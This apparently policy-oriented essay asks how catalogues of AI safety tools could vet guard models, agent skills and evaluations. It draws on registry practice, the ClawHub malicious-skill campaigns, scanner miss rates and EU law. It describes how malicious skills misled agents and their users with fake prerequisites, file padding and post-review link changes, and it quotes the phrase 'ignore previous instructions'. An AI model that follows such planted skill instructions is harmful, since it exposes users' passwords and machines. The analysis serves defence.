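- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the least accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but engineers who took their own measurements found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if the auditors were inventing numbers that looked safe but not suspiciously good.

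Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings under the existing system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not fully explain the improvement. The factories also responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites.

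A guard maker that chooses its own test set, or pays a laboratory to run the test, is much like a factory that hires its own auditor. A volunteer catalogue could copy some of the new system. Its editors could assign reviewers at random, excluding anyone who works for the maker or a competitor, and have a second person repeat a fifth of the tests, or eight tools in a catalogue of 40. Repeating a test should be easier than in Gujarat, because a guard usually gives similar verdicts on the same prompts, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

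But a catalogue that copied only random assignment and repeat tests might not achieve an 80 per cent reduction. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, without a fee high enough to cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor may still skip the work. Volunteer reviewers receive no fee, so they may also skip it when they are short of time.

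The fall in pollution would be harder to reproduce than the honest reporting. Gujarat's regulator could punish factories severely, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to nearly 10 per cent of the factories that later submitted audits. A catalogue can only remove a tool and explain why. That could hurt a company that uses its listing to sell audits, but it wouldn't worry a maker whose users find the tool through GitHub or a package registry.

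## What does review before listing achieve, and what does it miss?

A catalogue has the most influence over a toolmaker before it lists the tool, because a maker who wants the listing has a reason to fix whatever the reviewers find. npm and PyPI give up this influence by letting anyone with an account publish a package within minutes, without human approval. Several other open-source software collections check packages before accepting them.

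### Who reviews what?

Debian is a Linux distribution, an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs. CRAN, Bioconductor and rOpenSci collect packages for the R language. Bioconductor specialises in biological data and rOpenSci in tools for scientific research.

| Collection | Check before a new package appears | Usual wait | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
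| npm, PyPI | No human approval | Minutes | Malware or a breach of the rules |
| Debian | Volunteers check licences and packaging | Days to months | Serious bugs that nobody fixes |
| CRAN | Automated tests, then a volunteer's inspection | Days to weeks | Failed tests that the maintainer doesn't fix by a deadline |
| Bioconductor | Automated builds and a reviewer | Weeks | Repeated build failures |
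| rOpenSci | An editor and usually two outside reviewers | Often months | Loss of maintenance |

Debian's reviewers don't audit the code for malware, and new versions of an accepted package usually skip their queue. But a new version normally spends two to ten days in Debian's "unstable" branch before it can move to "testing", and a serious bug report stops it. Most users wait for the stable release, which comes out about every two years. The malicious version of xz-utils got as far as testing but never reached a stable release, so the delay protected most Debian users from an attack that the review had missed.

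CRAN pays more attention to breakage. Before it accepts an update, it also tests the CRAN packages that depend on the updated one. If the update breaks any of them, CRAN expects the maintainer to warn the affected packages' authors and give them time to adapt. npm has no such step. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan, 2024) cites a study of 384 npm packages, 11.7 per cent of which ran into breaking changes after dependency updates. CRAN's tests address this problem directly, though measuring the benefit would require the same study on both registries.

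CRAN also removes packages that nobody repairs by its deadline, which can hurt well-maintained packages that depend on them. The maintainers of these dependent packages must quickly find a replacement or risk having their packages removed too. Bioconductor gives more notice by marking a failing package as deprecated in one of its twice-yearly releases and removing it from the next, so users have about six months to switch.

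Only rOpenSci's reviewers routinely check anything close to validity. They install the package, try it out, and state on a public form whether its functional claims hold.

### Is it the review or the size?

CRAN has had far less malware than npm, but it is also much smaller. Mens and Decan count about 27,000 packages on CRAN in October 2024 and 4.9 million on npm, roughly 180 times as many. If npm removed 1,000 malicious packages in a year, CRAN would have five or six at the same rate per package, so a year with none would be good evidence that something other than size protected it.

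However, attackers often publish malicious packages in batches. If 20 campaigns produced those 1,000 packages, the same rate would mean one campaign on CRAN about every nine years. Several years without a malicious package would then be weak evidence that its reviewers are effective.

ClawHub provides a better test of the effect of size. It is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. In early 2026 ClawHub was about a tenth the size of CRAN, and its main barrier to publishing was that publishers needed a GitHub account at least a week old. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), an audit by a security company, found that 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills (12 per cent) were malicious. Of these, 335 came from one campaign.

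So a small collection isn't safe if anyone can publish and the users have something worth stealing. Many of the skills targeted cryptocurrency traders, who are more tempting to rob than most R users, so the comparison with CRAN isn't entirely fair. But even a quick human review would probably have stopped most of this campaign, because the skills all used nearly identical tactics. Their "prerequisites" sections contained instructions to download a password-protected file or paste a disguised command into the user's computer.

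### Staged status

A catalogue can assign projects to levels instead of only accepting or rejecting them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running applications in the cloud, has three levels, and a technical committee votes on each promotion.

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | An application showing that the project fits the foundation's field, and acceptance of its code of conduct and intellectual-property rules |
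| Incubating | At least three independent organisations that use the project in production, active maintainers, and a process for handling vulnerability reports |
| Graduated | Maintainers from at least two organisations, an independent security audit, a badge for good security practice, and documented governance |

The committee interviews some of the adopters instead of relying on the project's own list. It can also archive a project that has lost its maintainers.

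A catalogue of AI safety tools with levels like these could map the whole field and still offer developers its top level as a shortlist. Requiring maintainers from two organisations would also have given developers a useful warning about LLM Guard, which depended on one company.

But use in production is weaker evidence for a guard model than for infrastructure, because a guard model produces no error when it misses something. For safety tools, the top level would also need an independent test of detection and false alarm rates. Each project's level should show the date it was awarded, since a project can lose its maintainers after it graduates.

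### What does OpenSSF Scorecard predict?

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free program that examines a project's repository and rates its security practices. For instance, it checks whether maintainers review code changes and use a tool that updates dependencies, and whether the project has known vulnerabilities. It also looks for unpinned dependencies in the build, such as LiteLLM's copy of Trivy.

According to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), Scorecard gives each of 18 checks a score from 0 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high-risk checks, 5 for medium-risk checks and 2.5 for low-risk checks. If Scorecard can't reach a conclusion on a check, it records −1 and leaves that check out of the average.

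This last rule can flatter a project. Suppose a project has only two results, a 10 on a high-risk check and a 0 on a medium-risk one:

(10 × 7.5 + 0 × 5) ÷ (7.5 + 5) = 6

If the second result were inconclusive instead, the overall score would be 10. A catalogue that shows only the overall score hides this difference, so it should also show how many checks were conclusive.

*DCI* (2026) cites a regression study in which each extra point on a project's overall score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. This is probably because projects with good practices tend to be popular, so more people look for flaws in them. A neglected project may have just as many flaws that nobody has reported. The result doesn't show that the practices are useless, but a catalogue can't assume that a project with a high score will have few reported vulnerabilities.

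Scorecard's "Maintained" check mainly counts commits and replies to issues over the previous 90 days, so a finished package can score 0 just as an abandoned one can. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites earlier work in which 75.9 per cent of PyPI packages scored 0. A catalogue would do better to print the date of the last code change.

Scorecard also needs a code repository on GitHub or GitLab, so it can rate the program that runs a guard model, but it doesn't examine weights on Hugging Face.

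### How well do malware scanners work?

Hugging Face lets people upload models without prior approval and scans the files automatically. One of its checks compares file hashes with the database of VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. This can identify known malware, but a newly written malicious file won't match because its hash is new.

Protect AI also scans models for Hugging Face. By April 2025 it had checked 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These totals can't show how many malicious models the scanner missed or how many warnings were false, because nobody had established whether each model was malicious.

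At least some malicious models got past Picklescan. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs describes models his team found on Hugging Face in early 2025. Their publishers had packed the pickle files in a type of archive that Picklescan couldn't open. Hugging Face removed the models after ReversingLabs reported them.

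*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in six open-source scanners of agent skills, using 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public skill hubs use four of the scanners, and the other two, including skill-vetter, come from the wider community. Most of the six can use a language model to judge what a skill does, and their results depend heavily on which model they use.

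| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | None | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
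| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

ClawHub combines its own rules with other scanners, so its overall miss rate for malicious skills is not 92.6 per cent. The rates for all the scanners probably make them look somewhat better than they are, because Yang and colleagues left out risky skills without clear malicious intent. The scanners also tended to do worse on skills from real marketplaces than on skills that researchers had written as tests.

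In many of the misses, the scanner detected the harmful behaviour but the language model then dismissed it. This happened in 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses across three models, and in 151 of skill-vetter's 177. The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords or local data. One scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how such keys are normally used.

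Red-teaming tools are likely to cause even more false alarms, because they contain hostile prompts by design. A scanner that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" can't easily distinguish a test suite from an attack. An editor who rejected every flagged tool might exclude some of the most useful ones.

Scanners are more useful for deciding what a person should read. Suppose publishers submit 10,000 skills, of which 1 per cent are malicious. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter would flag about 717, including 93 of the 100 malicious ones, so reviewers could read those instead of all 10,000. They would miss the other seven, though checking a random sample of the unflagged skills might catch some.

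### What did ClawHub add after the attacks?

In February 2026, after the first reports of malware, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. A language model also reads each skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes or a scanner is updated to detect a new threat. OpenClaw warned from the start that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

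Later that month, Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills, out of more than 10,700. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills between February and May and found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the original campaign, and ClawHub had given one of these a "Pass". Another contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for some scanners to examine. ClawHub deleted all five and banned the publishers' accounts. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, and five examples aren't enough to tell how common they were.

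ClawHub added NVIDIA's SkillSpector in June. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can now report skills, and ClawHub can hide a listing while staff investigate. ClawHub can also ban publishers, who can appeal. Bans matter because some attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names, as *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found.

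*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. Several of the researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation or NVIDIA. ClawHub's automated review, which relied almost entirely on GPT-5.5, had labelled 206 of the skills (0.3 per cent) malicious.

This is far below the 12 per cent that Koi found in February, but scanning doesn't account for the whole drop. ClawHub had grown so much that 824 malicious skills would have made up only 1.2 per cent of the total even if nobody had removed any. Koi's team had also confirmed each of its original findings, whereas the later figure is based on automated verdicts and includes some tools ClawHub had blocked for enabling abuse.

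Koc and colleagues also compared the results of three scanners. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 468 were flagged by all three. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub had labelled malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. VirusTotal mostly recognises harmful files, whereas SkillSpector checks for too much access or unclear instructions, which can be risky even if the publisher is honest.

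A catalogue should therefore show what each scanner examined instead of merging the results into one mark. It should also be careful with warnings that apply to half its entries, because users will soon learn to ignore them.

Passing several audits doesn't guarantee safety either. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that a malicious skill was still listed on another hub, skills.sh, in November with a "PASS" from three separate audits. The skill included a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded the attacker's file. Two other hubs in Yang and colleagues' survey, SkillsMP and skills.rest, had no scanner.

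Some harmful behaviour also begins after the review. Unit 42 found one skill that gave financial advice and fetched its product links from the publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher could change those links at any time without changing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

The npm package postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI agents send email, was harmless for more than a dozen versions. In September 2025, its publisher released a version that secretly copied every message to an outside address. A careful review of the first version would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers have to examine new versions too, or approve only the version they have read.

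### How does Inspect Evals accept evaluations?

Approval in Inspect Evals, a collection of AI safety and capability tests, applies to particular versions. The tests run on Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation harness. AISI launched the collection in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, names itself as the current maintainer in *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

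Contributors to Inspect Evals used to submit their code to the collection itself. Its *Evaluation Checklist* describes a demanding process in which contributors prepared a report on the evaluation's results and a human maintainer then reviewed the code, usually within a few days. By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and this approach had become too much work.

On 8 May, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations and became a register for them. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one exact commit. The project's *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change. First, evaluations need stable versions of their dependencies to produce repeatable results, but different evaluations in one package can need conflicting versions. Second, thorough quality checks discouraged contributors and took more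 work than the maintainers could sustain.

A submission goes through two sets of checks. Automated tests confirm that the file is complete, the repository is public, the commit exists and the evaluation's name isn't already in use. Nobody can waive these. Then Claude reads the code to answer four questions:

- Does each test the contributor lists exist in the code?
- Does the code include a dataset and a way to score the answers?
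- Does the description match what the code does?
- Does the code contain obvious dangers, such as theft of passwords?

Claude also points out similar evaluations, but these warnings don't block a submission. If Claude finds a more serious problem, the contributor can fix it or appeal. A maintainer can overrule the finding, even if it concerns security, so users depend on the maintainers' judgement and on the security of the maintainers' accounts. A human reviewer also contacts the evaluation's listed maintainers before accepting the entry.

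This check is stricter in one respect than an editor's reading at the OECD, because Claude compares the description with the code. The exact commit also protects users if an attacker later takes over the contributor's repository. The instructions are less clear about data that an evaluation downloads when it runs. *About the Register* requires contributors to fix the versions of such outside files, but the register's user guide doesn't list this requirement. If the files can change, the same commit may give different results later.

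To update an entry, a contributor has to submit the new commit, which triggers another review by Claude. Changing only the reported results doesn't trigger this review, so a contributor could publish better scores without Claude checking them, although a person still has to accept the change.

Generality Labs still maintains the older evaluations, which remain in the collection. It accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved. Other people can report a fault and upload records of the run where it occurred. AI agents do some of the maintenance, such as finding the cause of a failed test and proposing a fix.

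Inspect Evals still publishes guidance on validity, but new entries no longer have to follow it. An evaluation with faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified could therefore satisfy all four of Claude's questions. The maintainers plan to show users which quality standards each evaluation meets, perhaps as a checklist, but not to require those standards for entry.

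## Who checks the catalogue, and what would its rules cost to run?

Inspect Evals, like any catalogue that does more than list tools, depends on the people who run it. Reviewers can be careless or biased, and attackers can steal their passwords.

### The regress argument

In its strictest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer should rely on a tool only if a trustworthy checker has approved it.
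2. A checker is trustworthy only if another trustworthy checker has approved it.
3. A chain of checkers can't go on for ever, and checkers who approve one another in a circle prove nothing.

It follows that no developer should rely on any tool. Ancient Greek sceptics used the same form of argument against knowledge in general. The problem is also practical, since attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, the tool it ran to check its software for flaws.

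A developer who can repeat a test doesn't have to trust the person who ran it first, so not every checker needs another checker. If a catalogue publishes its prompts, the right answers, and the guard's exact version and settings, anyone with a suitable computer can run the guard again and compare the results.

Most developers will never repeat a catalogue's tests, but they benefit if a few people do. Suppose each false result has a 5 per cent chance of being repeated and exposed by an outsider. A catalogue that invents 20 results then has a 64 per cent chance of getting caught (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64), while one that invents a single result has a 5 per cent chance. So repeatable tests protect users well against habitual dishonesty but poorly against an occasional mistake.

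Private test sets are harder to check because nobody outside can repeat the tests. But a catalogue has good reason to keep its prompts secret, since guard makers can train on published ones. The editors can publish a hash of the test file before testing starts and release the file when they retire the prompts. Outsiders have to trust the editors until the release, when they can rerun the old tests and use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the results.

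Some tests also need rare expertise or legal permission. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so only a few authorised organisations can test a detector on real images. ROOST's research into these detectors is valuable partly because hardly anyone else could do it, but this also makes it hard for others to repeat.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal a fault in the test itself. The flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified could reject the same working solutions every time a company ran it.

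Where outsiders can't repeat a check, the best substitute is probably to give a second group with different interests the right to object. The European Union does this in its Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some of these products. Before a new body starts work, the member states and the European Commission have a period to raise doubts about its competence. An incompetent assessor would have to get past several governments, though this leaves open who checks the governments.

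### Controls on the catalogue itself

Most of the controls a catalogue needs already exist somewhere, though usually not in a catalogue of AI safety tools.

| Control | What the catalogue would do | Working precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | State what each status requires | The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's three levels |
| Public log | Record each decision, with its date and reasons | rOpenSci's public reviews |
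| Declared interests | Name reviewers' employers and the catalogue's funders | Research journals |
| Outside spot checks | Let outsiders examine a sample of entries | Kaye and Dixon's review of the OECD's catalogue |
| Appeals | Have somebody new reconsider a decision | ClawHub, for banned publishers |
| Protected accounts | Require a second login factor for every editor | PyPI, for all users since 2024 |
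| Delisting notices | Warn people who already use the tool | Dependabot alerts, for vulnerable packages |

The OECD didn't commission Kaye and Dixon's review, which shows that a spot check of public entries doesn't need the catalogue's cooperation. A spot check should also list the entries concerned. Kaye and Dixon count nine entries that use SHAP, three that use LIME and three that use the four-fifths rule, which makes 15, but elsewhere they write of "at least 12 items". Both figures can be right if some entries use more than one method, though readers need the list to be sure.

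LiteLLM's October attack relied on stolen tokens, so a second login factor would not have been enough to stop it. A catalogue could require two editors, each with their own hardware key, to restore a suspended tool or delete a warning. One editor should be enough to add a warning, since a mistaken warning does less harm than a delay during an attack.

The timing of appeals should also depend on the danger. If a release contains malware, the editors should suspend the tool at once and hear the maker afterwards. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets a national authority have a product withdrawn that is dangerous despite complying with the law. The Commission then consults the company and decides whether the authority was right. A disputed test score is less urgent, so the editors can label the result as under appeal while somebody else reviews it.

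Delisting notices are the hardest control to copy. Dependabot can read a project's list of dependencies, but a catalogue has no record of who followed its links. It can offer email alerts and a machine-readable status file, and report malware to the OpenSSF list, which other scanners read. None of this will reach a developer who visited once and never subscribed. A catalogue could reach more developers by putting the subscription button beside the download link.

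### What the World Privacy Forum proposed

Kaye and Dixon also drew up rules for organisations that publish collections of AI governance tools. They started from the OECD's own classification scheme and expanded it into a record with ten parts:

- general information, including the context of use
- technical specifications
- intended users
- usability and accessibility
- trustworthiness, including privacy and security
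- performance, including validity
- updates and maintenance
- cost and licence
- data policy
- funding and conflicts of interest

They want publishers to demand thorough documentation before listing any tool, however simple. The documentation should describe the tool's suitable uses, its version history, and how to complain. They also suggest that publishers try to make tools fail, as researchers did when they attacked LIME and SHAP and showed that the methods did not fulfil their stated purpose.

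For testing, they recommend the plan-do-check-act cycle from ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Before the test, the tester decides what the tool must achieve and what score is too low. The tester then runs the test, looks for weaknesses in it, publishes the results and improves the tool. A catalogue is most likely to skip looking for weaknesses in its own test, the step that revealed the problems with SWE-bench Verified.

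The proposals address conflicts of interest better than attacks. Kaye and Dixon suggest disclosing who has authority to modify some tools' source code, which would have drawn attention to event-stream's new maintainer. But none of the ten parts ties the record to a particular release. Kaye and Dixon also put user ratings in the same part as validity, and fake GitHub stars show how easily people can buy ratings.

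### A guard model's year in a catalogue

An invented example shows how these rules might work together. Sandpiper is a small guard model for English and Portuguese chat services, and one person maintains it in her spare time. The catalogue gives "Tested" status to guards that catch at least 85 per cent of 315 harmful prompts and flag at most 3 per cent of 300 harmless ones. It retests them every six months with new prompts.

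The table shows what a visitor would read on each date in 2027. The last two rows are alternative endings.

| Date | Status | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Tested | Version 1.2.0 (hashes below) caught 284 of 315 harmful prompts (90%) and flagged 6 of 300 harmless ones (2%). One maintainer. The reviewer has no interests to declare. Next test: July. |
| 12 July | Failed retest, under appeal | Version 1.2.0 caught 246 of 315 new harmful prompts (78%). The minimum is 85%. A second reviewer got the same result. |
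| 9 August | Listed, below standard | Six prompts had doubtful labels. Without them, version 1.2.0 caught 246 of 309 (80%). |
| 14 September, 08:00 UTC | Suspended | Do not install version 1.2.1, which steals passwords. If you installed it after 02:10 UTC today, replace every password and key on that machine. We know of no malware in version 1.2.0. |
| 22 November, if she recovers the project | Tested | Version 1.3.0 (hashes below) caught 281 of 315 harmful prompts (89%) and flagged 7 of 300 harmless ones (2%). Two maintainers, one since October. Attackers published version 1.2.1 on 14 September. |
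| 14 December, if she doesn't reply | Removed | The maintainer has not answered since 14 September. Version 1.2.0 has no known malware but failed its last test. Two alternatives appear below. |

The July result is too low to blame on chance. A guard that really caught 85 per cent of such prompts would score 246 or lower in fewer than one in 500 tests. The maintainer appeals because she thinks 12 of the missed prompts were harmless. Two reviewers who took no part in the test agree about six of them, which changes the score slightly but not the outcome.

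The editors keep Sandpiper in the catalogue after this failure. A guard that catches 80 per cent of harmful messages may still be the best available for some services, and developers who can see the number can decide whether to use it. The January result also stays on the page with its date, because it shows how quickly the guard fell behind.

In September someone steals the maintainer's PyPI token and uploads a malicious version of the program that runs the model. PyPI quarantines it at 04:30, a malware record appears at 07:20, and the catalogue's hourly script suspends the entry at 08:00. An editor confirms the suspension later that morning. The suspension comes too late to protect anyone who installed the program between 02:10 and 04:30, but the catalogue's subscribers learn within hours that they need to replace their passwords.

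If the maintainer recovers the project, the editors treat version 1.3.0 as a new tool and repeat every check. She has retrained the model, switched to trusted publishing and found a second maintainer, which makes Sandpiper less dependent on one person. But event-stream's new maintainer was also a volunteer, so the editors decide to inspect the next three releases.

If she never replies, the editors remove Sandpiper from the search results after three months but keep its page at the same address. Someone who inherits an old project and looks up the guard will find an explanation instead of an error message.

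### How much work is this?

Retesting is the largest cost. If a catalogue has 200 entries and tests each one twice a year, at four hours per test, it needs 1,600 hours a year, or about one full-time post (46 working weeks of 35 hours is 1,610 hours). If it fully tests only 40 entries, it needs 320 hours.

Other tasks add to both plans. The figures below are also assumptions, and anyone planning a catalogue should replace them with their own.

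| Task | Assumption | Hours with 40 full tests | Hours with 200 full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | Twice a year, four hours each | 320 | 1,600 |
| Repeat tests by a second person | One fifth of full tests | 64 | 320 |
| Basic checks on the other 160 entries | Twice a year, 10 minutes each | 53 | 0 |
| New prompts | Five languages, twice a year, 20.5 hours each | 205 | 205 |
| Appeals and incidents | 20 cases, five hours each | 100 | 100 |
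| Total | | 742 | 2,225 |

The smaller plan needs a little under half a post and the larger one about 1.4 posts. The share of repeat tests comes from the Gujarat experiment. A language model drafts 615 prompts in each language, and two people each spend a minute checking every draft. Guards that cover the same language can share the prompts, so adding another English guard takes much less work than adding a first guard for Tamil.

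Four hours is reasonable for running a guard on prepared prompts and writing up the result, but far too little for auditing a benchmark. OpenAI looked at about 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and even half an hour on each would take about 69 hours. A catalogue with many benchmarks would have to audit a few of them thoroughly and label the others as unaudited.

The editors also have to choose which 40 tools to test. They could start with the most widely used tools and those whose failure would do the most harm, then add a few at random so that no maker can count on avoiding a test. They could also copy European market regulators, who run "sweeps", or simultaneous checks of one type of product, when complaints suggest a common problem. For example, if new slang gets past one guard, the editors could try it on all of them.

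A small catalogue doesn't have to make this choice. Testing OWASP's 40 open-source entries twice a year would take 320 hours under the same assumptions, though its 238 commercial entries would take another 1,904.

### Could somebody sue the catalogue?

The OECD states in its disclaimer that it "cannot be held responsible" for problems resulting from its links to other people's tools. That is sensible for a list of links. But "caught 284 of 315 harmful prompts" is the catalogue's own statement, and a developer who lost money by relying on it might argue that the editors had been careless.

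European product liability law mainly targets manufacturers. They may have to pay for damage from an unsafe product even if they were not at fault, including when the danger comes from a missing security update. A catalogue that only describes a guard doesn't manufacture it. In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission says that mere source code isn't a product under the liability rules, though national law may still make its supplier liable.

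Carelessness is the more realistic risk for a catalogue, and the law on it differs between countries. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a client. The judges accepted that a careless statement can make its author liable, but the agency lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A clear disclaimer therefore helps protect a catalogue, at least in England.

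It may help less if an organisation presents itself as a certifier. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. Approving a quality system is different from testing the implants, and patients could easily confuse the two. A catalogue can reduce such confusion by stating exactly what it tested and avoiding words such as "certified" or "safe".

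Toolmakers might also sue over a false report that their guard had failed. A published method, a repeat test and an appeal would make such an error less likely and help the editors show that they had acted carefully.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act apply to a catalogue?

The Act mainly regulates companies that supply digital products commercially in the EU. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from, but it places lighter duties on organisations classed as stewards.

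A steward is an organisation other than a manufacturer that systematically supports the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability, according to the definition quoted in OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* says the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. are very probably stewards. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators. CRA Compliance Hub's *Open-source software steward* adds that they must report some vulnerabilities and incidents, depending on their involvement. Regulators can't fine them.

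A catalogue that only describes tools and links to them is almost certainly not a steward, because it neither supports their development nor keeps them viable. Organisations that host software are a less clear case. In the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, the EU states that hosting alone doesn't count as supplying a product on the market, but it also lists hosting among the activities that can amount to sustained support. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance resolves this project by project, and that hosting a project without supporting it systematically isn't enough to make an organisation a steward.

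*EU CRA*, a commentary on the Act, says a recital can clarify an ambiguous article but can't override a clear one. This limit matters more for package registries than for catalogues, since a catalogue that hosts nothing doesn't need the hosting exemption. The forum post *The R open source ecosystem and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* reports that an R Consortium working group expected the Act to affect all R package repositories and was looking for volunteers to clarify stewards' duties.

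An organisation that publishes a catalogue can also be the steward of something else. ROOST may be the steward of its rules engine, Osprey, without owing any duties to the other tools in its list. A catalogue's publisher could become the steward of an abandoned guard by paying its developers and planning its releases.

Sandpiper probably has no steward. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, an individual who offers a free version of open-source software is outside the Act's scope for that version. If Sandpiper's maintainer set up a company that also sold an enterprise version, the company would be the manufacturer of the paid version and have a steward's duties for the free one. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) stresses that nobody becomes a steward by default and that a mature project is fine without one.

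But a company that builds Sandpiper into a commercial product has to examine it with due care, and a catalogue's dated record could help by providing evidence about the program that runs the model. Whether the Act covers the weights is less clear, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

The Act could also help pay for some of the checking. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which users, public bodies or companies that build on the software could finance. Toolmakers would then not have to pay their own examiners, the way websites paid TRUSTe. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, found that no such programme existed by September 2026. Any future programme will cover cybersecurity, so somebody else will still have to test, for example, whether a guard recognises threats in Portuguese.

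### One catalogue or several?

A single official catalogue would save work, because toolmakers would submit their tools once and developers would know where to look. François and colleagues report that duplicated tools and a lack of common standards already make safety work slower and more expensive for developers. Several catalogues with different forms and test methods could make this worse.

Kaye and Dixon want the OECD to define good practice for catalogue publishers, and NIST to recommend how to develop, evaluate and use the tools. Any number of catalogues could follow the same standard, so the proposals are narrower than the call for a central authority suggested by Biometric Update's headline, *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting*.

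The main danger of a single catalogue is that its mistakes would affect everyone. Its funding could also run out, as the CVE programme's nearly did in 2025. François and colleagues want safety tools to reflect different cultures and languages, and one group of editors is unlikely to know enough about all of them. A children's charity and a bank may reasonably disagree about which false alarms are acceptable.

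Several catalogues give better protection than one only if they do some of their own testing. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious fault 20 per cent of the time. Two independent reviewers will both miss it 4 per cent of the time, but if one copies the other's result, both will miss it 20 per cent of the time. The misspelling that spread through three vulnerability databases shows how easily copied entries can be mistaken for independent agreement.

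Complete independence takes a lot of time. If three catalogues each fully tested the same 40 tools, they would spend 960 hours a year in total. If they divided the tools between them and had a different catalogue repeat a fifth of the tests, they would need 384 hours, the same as one catalogue running all of those tests alone.

Competition also lets toolmakers advertise only the most generous verdict. The graders of MCP servers already differ so much that a maker could look for one that would give its server an A. Catalogues could make this harder by sharing an identifier for each release and publishing results in a common format, so that a search for a tool brings up all its results. They could still set different pass marks. If Sandpiper passed in one catalogue and failed in another, a developer could check whether both had tested the same version, in the same language, on the same kinds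 of message.
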